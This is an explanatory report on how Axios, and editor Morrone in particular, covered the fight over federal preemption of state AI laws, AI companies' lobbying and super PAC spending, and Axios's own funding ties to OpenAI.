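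## How does Axios report the fight over state laws and the industry's lobbying?

Axios covered the fight over state AI laws mostly in AI+ Government, which Morrone isn't known to have edited, and in news stories whose reporters are often unconfirmed. In her one confirmed policy story, Morrone covers the public mood behind the fight but doesn't mention state AI laws.

### Morrone's story from the AI+DC Summit

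On March 26, 2026, Morrone reported on the AI+DC Summit, a conference that Axios had held in Washington the day before. Her argument was that Silicon Valley's confidence had clashed with Washington's anxiety. The industry promised jobs, productivity and a better daily life, she wrote in Axios, but Americans were worried about their kids, their power bills and their livelihoods. She quoted four speakers:

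| Speaker | Main point | What the speaker wanted from government |
|---|---|---|
| Dina Powell McCormick, president of Meta | AI is an "equalizer" that could open up industries and jobs | Nothing specific (she asked rival companies to cooperate on safety) |
| Senator Mark Warner, Democrat | AI companies need more empathy, or both left and right will turn on them | No moratorium on new data centers |
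| Michael Kratsios, White House science and tech adviser | The administration can promote AI and still address public fears | Protection for consumers from higher energy costs |
| Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | AI harms children and communities near data centers | Requirements for tech companies to address those harms |

The story is about 350 words long and has little policy detail. Morrone mentioned President Trump's pledge on energy costs and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers, which Warner called "idiocy". She didn't say what child safety rules Hawley wanted or mention the framework for AI legislation that the White House had sent Congress five days before the summit.

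Her most useful passage describes how Kratsios, when pressed on jobs, child safety and costs, kept returning to the energy pledge and offered nothing new on guardrails. Readers could learn from this where the administration had no ready answer.

Morrone's evidence of public anxiety came from politicians. Warner, for example, said AI was less popular than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. He was probably referring to an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, which Axios covered in *AI CEOs are scaring America*.

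Axios also led that day's AI+ with the story. Morrone and the copy editor are the only editors credited on the issue, so it's unclear who edited her story.

### From a ten-year ban to a possible trade

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, follows the text through Congress for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposed it:

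- The House version covered the whole country but exempted some criminal laws.
- Senator Ted Cruz dropped that exemption in the Senate version.
- After the Senate's rules adviser raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to federal broadband money. The bill added $500 million, but Alvarez thinks the wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion program at stake.
- Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then cut the ban to five years, before Blackburn turned against it.

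Senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Alvarez, who opposes the moratorium, argues that it failed because of how Cruz drafted it to fit the Senate's budget rules, and that the vote didn't mean nearly every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. That helps explain why Republicans tried again within months. In Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025), two House aides described a plan to add preemption to the annual defense bill. The circulating drafts ranged from limited preemption to text that mirrored California's new AI law. Axios called the effort a long shot, and Congress left preemption out of the bill.

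Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025, and Axios explained it in AI+ Government the next day. Under the order, the attorney general would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The commerce secretary would list the state laws that conflicted with the order and would set conditions on states' remaining broadband money.

Axios opened that item by writing that Trump had signed an order "to override state AI laws". That was his aim, but the order didn't cancel any state law. A state law stays in force unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state changes it. A week earlier, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) was clearer, describing a draft of the order as having "far less teeth than legislation".

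The item quoted Trump as saying companies couldn't seek "50 different approvals from 50 different states", and his former adviser Steve Bannon as calling preemption "AI Amnesty". It quoted no state lawmakers, so readers learned more about a dispute among Republicans than about why states had passed the laws.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its framework. Axios told AI+ Government readers that the framework combined preemption with proposals on child safety, communities, creators and censorship, and correctly predicted trouble in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework would also shield developers from lawsuits. Axios's summary left out that proposal, which mattered a great deal to companies. In April, Axios described the four-page framework as more a list of priorities than a plan.

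Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* reported that in June, the White House offered to support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes if Congress preempted some state laws. Blackburn led the talks. Axios noted that the White House hadn't had her support before, but her position had changed less than this suggests. When she opposed the moratorium in 2025, she said Congress first had to pass laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which was now part of the offer.

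In March, Axios reported that AI companies were "increasingly comfortable" with state laws. In June, it called preemption one of the tech industry's top priorities. Axios didn't reconcile the two claims. Both could be true, since a company can accept California's law and still prefer a single national one.

### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law that preempts state AI laws. The main attempts to preempt them in the past year were Trump's order, the framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The commission argues that existing federal law overrides some state rules. The privacy group EPIC replies that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

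Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In June they released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios thought at the time that the draft was unlikely to be the main AI bill of this Congress. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the preemption as limited to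 the areas that the bill itself would regulate.

On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 30 days and a state wanted reports within ten. The state could adopt its ten-day rule under a floor, but probably not under the existing bill. A floor would protect people in states with weak laws, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which they have been complaining about.

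Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Trump will still be able to veto bills.

### One national standard or many state laws?

The best argument for one standard is that a state that regulates the training of large models affects customers everywhere. Training is expensive, serving each extra customer is cheap, and a developer sells much the same model in every state. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) concludes that the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, partly because the federal government has expertise in national security. The paper compares model development with car emissions in the 1960s, when manufacturers adapted to two standards, California's and the federal one, but no more.

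Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, makes a less convincing argument. It estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion, but S&P Global (2025) explains that this figure assumes an AI-driven productivity boom.

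The best argument for state laws is that most have little to do with training models. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who hadn't consented, and 17 regulated AI in political advertising. Developers don't need a different model for each of these states. States can also try different approaches while Congress argues, and Alvarez points out that the 2025 moratorium would have stopped them without adding any federal protections.

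Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, said in Axios' *The U.S. Constitution should protect state-level AI regulation, Rep. Ross says* that the Constitution leaves states a lot of power over matters such as public safety. Her argument works better against an executive order than against an act of Congress, which can preempt state law.

These arguments are largely compatible. Congress could regulate the training of the most powerful models and leave most uses of AI to the states. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought broad preemption was probably unnecessary. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, which strengthens the case for a federal rule, although the two laws are similar.

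### What the lobbying figures show

The October 22, 2025, issue of AI+, which Morrone edited, mentioned lobbying in only one line, in a list of links. In that line, Axios wrote, without giving figures, that Big Tech was still outspending AI firms but that "the gap is narrowing".

Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), the story the newsletter linked to, shows that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose only from $920,000 to about $1 million in the third quarter. The big increases came from two chipmakers, Nvidia (from $620,000 to $1.9 million) and AMD (from $1.1 million to $1.5 million). The full story counted hardware companies along with AI firms, but the newsletter mentioned only "AI firms", so readers could easily have thought that companies like Anthropic were catching up quickly.

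They did gain ground the following year, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (both 2026).

| Company | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.6 million | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
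| Anthropic | $1 million | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | Not given | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent almost six times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in the first of these periods and about three times as much in the last. Ashley Gold, who has since left Axios for Semafor, reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026.

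Readers learn less about what the money was for. Companies give a total and a list of topics in federal disclosure forms, but they don't have to say what they asked for or how much they spent on each topic. Axios sometimes adds context, as when it explained that Anthropic had lobbied on military procurement and "acceptable use policy" during its dispute with the Pentagon. But it didn't report what wording Anthropic wanted.

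Axios came closer to tracing a change in a bill when it covered New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Sources told it that Governor Kathy Hochul had crossed out the original text and replaced it with something close to California's SB 53. Axios also mentioned "intense tech lobbying" in the states, but it did not say which company, if any, had asked for the change.

### Election money and public warnings

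Companies and their executives also spend money on elections, often through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money directly to candidates. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that super PACs and donations to projects such as Trump's White House ballroom might achieve more than ordinary lobbying.

The industry's contributions to political groups are much larger than its lobbying spending, and quarterly lobbying figures don't include them. Investors including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman put an initial $100 million into a super PAC called Leading the Future, according to the nonprofit Issue One. Anthropic gave $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action, the New York Post reported (Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That is about 11 times what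 Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

Axios did cover this spending, with headlines such as "OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky" on its *Tech Regulation* page. The March 20 issue of its AI+ Government newsletter reported that super PACs were spending "record amounts" against state candidates who wanted tougher rules, but didn't name the groups or give the amounts. The item was about a private group chat in which nine Democratic state legislators compared notes on lobbyists. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who founded the chat, said lobbyists were sometimes "saying different things to different people". Bores later lost a congressional primary in which groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI backed opposite sides, according to Earle.

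In *AI CEOs are scaring America*, Axios treated executives' public warnings as a form of marketing. If AI is extremely powerful and dangerous, people may conclude that only a few companies can build it safely, and investors may want to own those companies. Axios noted that Anthropic, whose chief executive has warned of huge job losses, raised $30 billion in February 2026. It added that the warnings "could also simply be honest".

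Successful fundraising doesn't show which explanation is right, because a sincere warning could attract investors too. Axios pointed out that the warnings also carry a risk, since frightened voters may demand regulation. That risk would matter less to a company that wants regulation, or that expects it to hurt competitors more. The story credits Eleanor Hawkins with contributing reporting, but its lead writer is unconfirmed.

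### Axios's own ties to AI companies

Axios takes money from some of the companies it covers. In January 2025, Axios (2025) announced a three-year deal in which OpenAI would pay for new local newsrooms in four cities. The deal let ChatGPT use Axios stories in its answers, with links, and let Axios build tools with OpenAI's technology. The companies have since expanded it to 13 local newsletters, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). They keep the price secret, although Axios's chief executive, VandeHei, called it "significant" in Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025).

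Axios discloses its deal with OpenAI in some stories. *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) ends with a note that OpenAI can access part of Axios's archives, helps pay for local newsrooms and provides AI tools, and that "Axios has editorial independence." According to CJR, OpenAI can also train its models on Axios's free stories, which the note didn't mention.

CJR also found that Axios leaves the disclosure out of most of its OpenAI coverage, unless the story is about media deals. The story with the disclosure ran on July 21, 2026, the same day as an Axios report on lobbying by OpenAI and its rivals that didn't include one. The October 2025 and March 2026 issues of AI+ that Morrone edited also had no disclosure, though both had full items on OpenAI. There is no sign that Morrone had any part in the deal or the disclosure policy.

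VandeHei told Nieman Lab that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI". He told CJR that the contract doesn't mention editorial independence because both sides took it for granted, and that readers can decide for themselves whether the coverage is biased. But readers who don't know about the deal can't take it into account. One Axios employee told CJR that the lack of transparency had made some reporters uneasy.

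There is no evidence so far that the deal has changed Axios's coverage. CJR noted that Axios has kept reporting allegations about ChatGPT's role in teenage suicides, as well as Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The October issue of AI+ that Morrone edited led with the privacy risks of OpenAI's new browser, and her March issue described some of the company's products as "energy-hungry" and "unprofitable". These examples can't rule out subtler effects, such as stories that nobody pursued. A comparison of Axios's OpenAI coverage before and after the deal would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

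Anthropic sponsored the March 24 session of Axios's AI+DC Summit, at which Ross defended state laws. Axios named Anthropic as the sponsor in its report and put the company's part under a separate heading, "Content from the sponsor's segment". Reporters Maria Curi and Ashley Gold interviewed the public officials, while Axios's publisher, Nicholas Johnston, interviewed Anthropic's head of economics. Morrone's story about the following day's sessions doesn't name a sponsor, and it is unconfirmed whether they had one.
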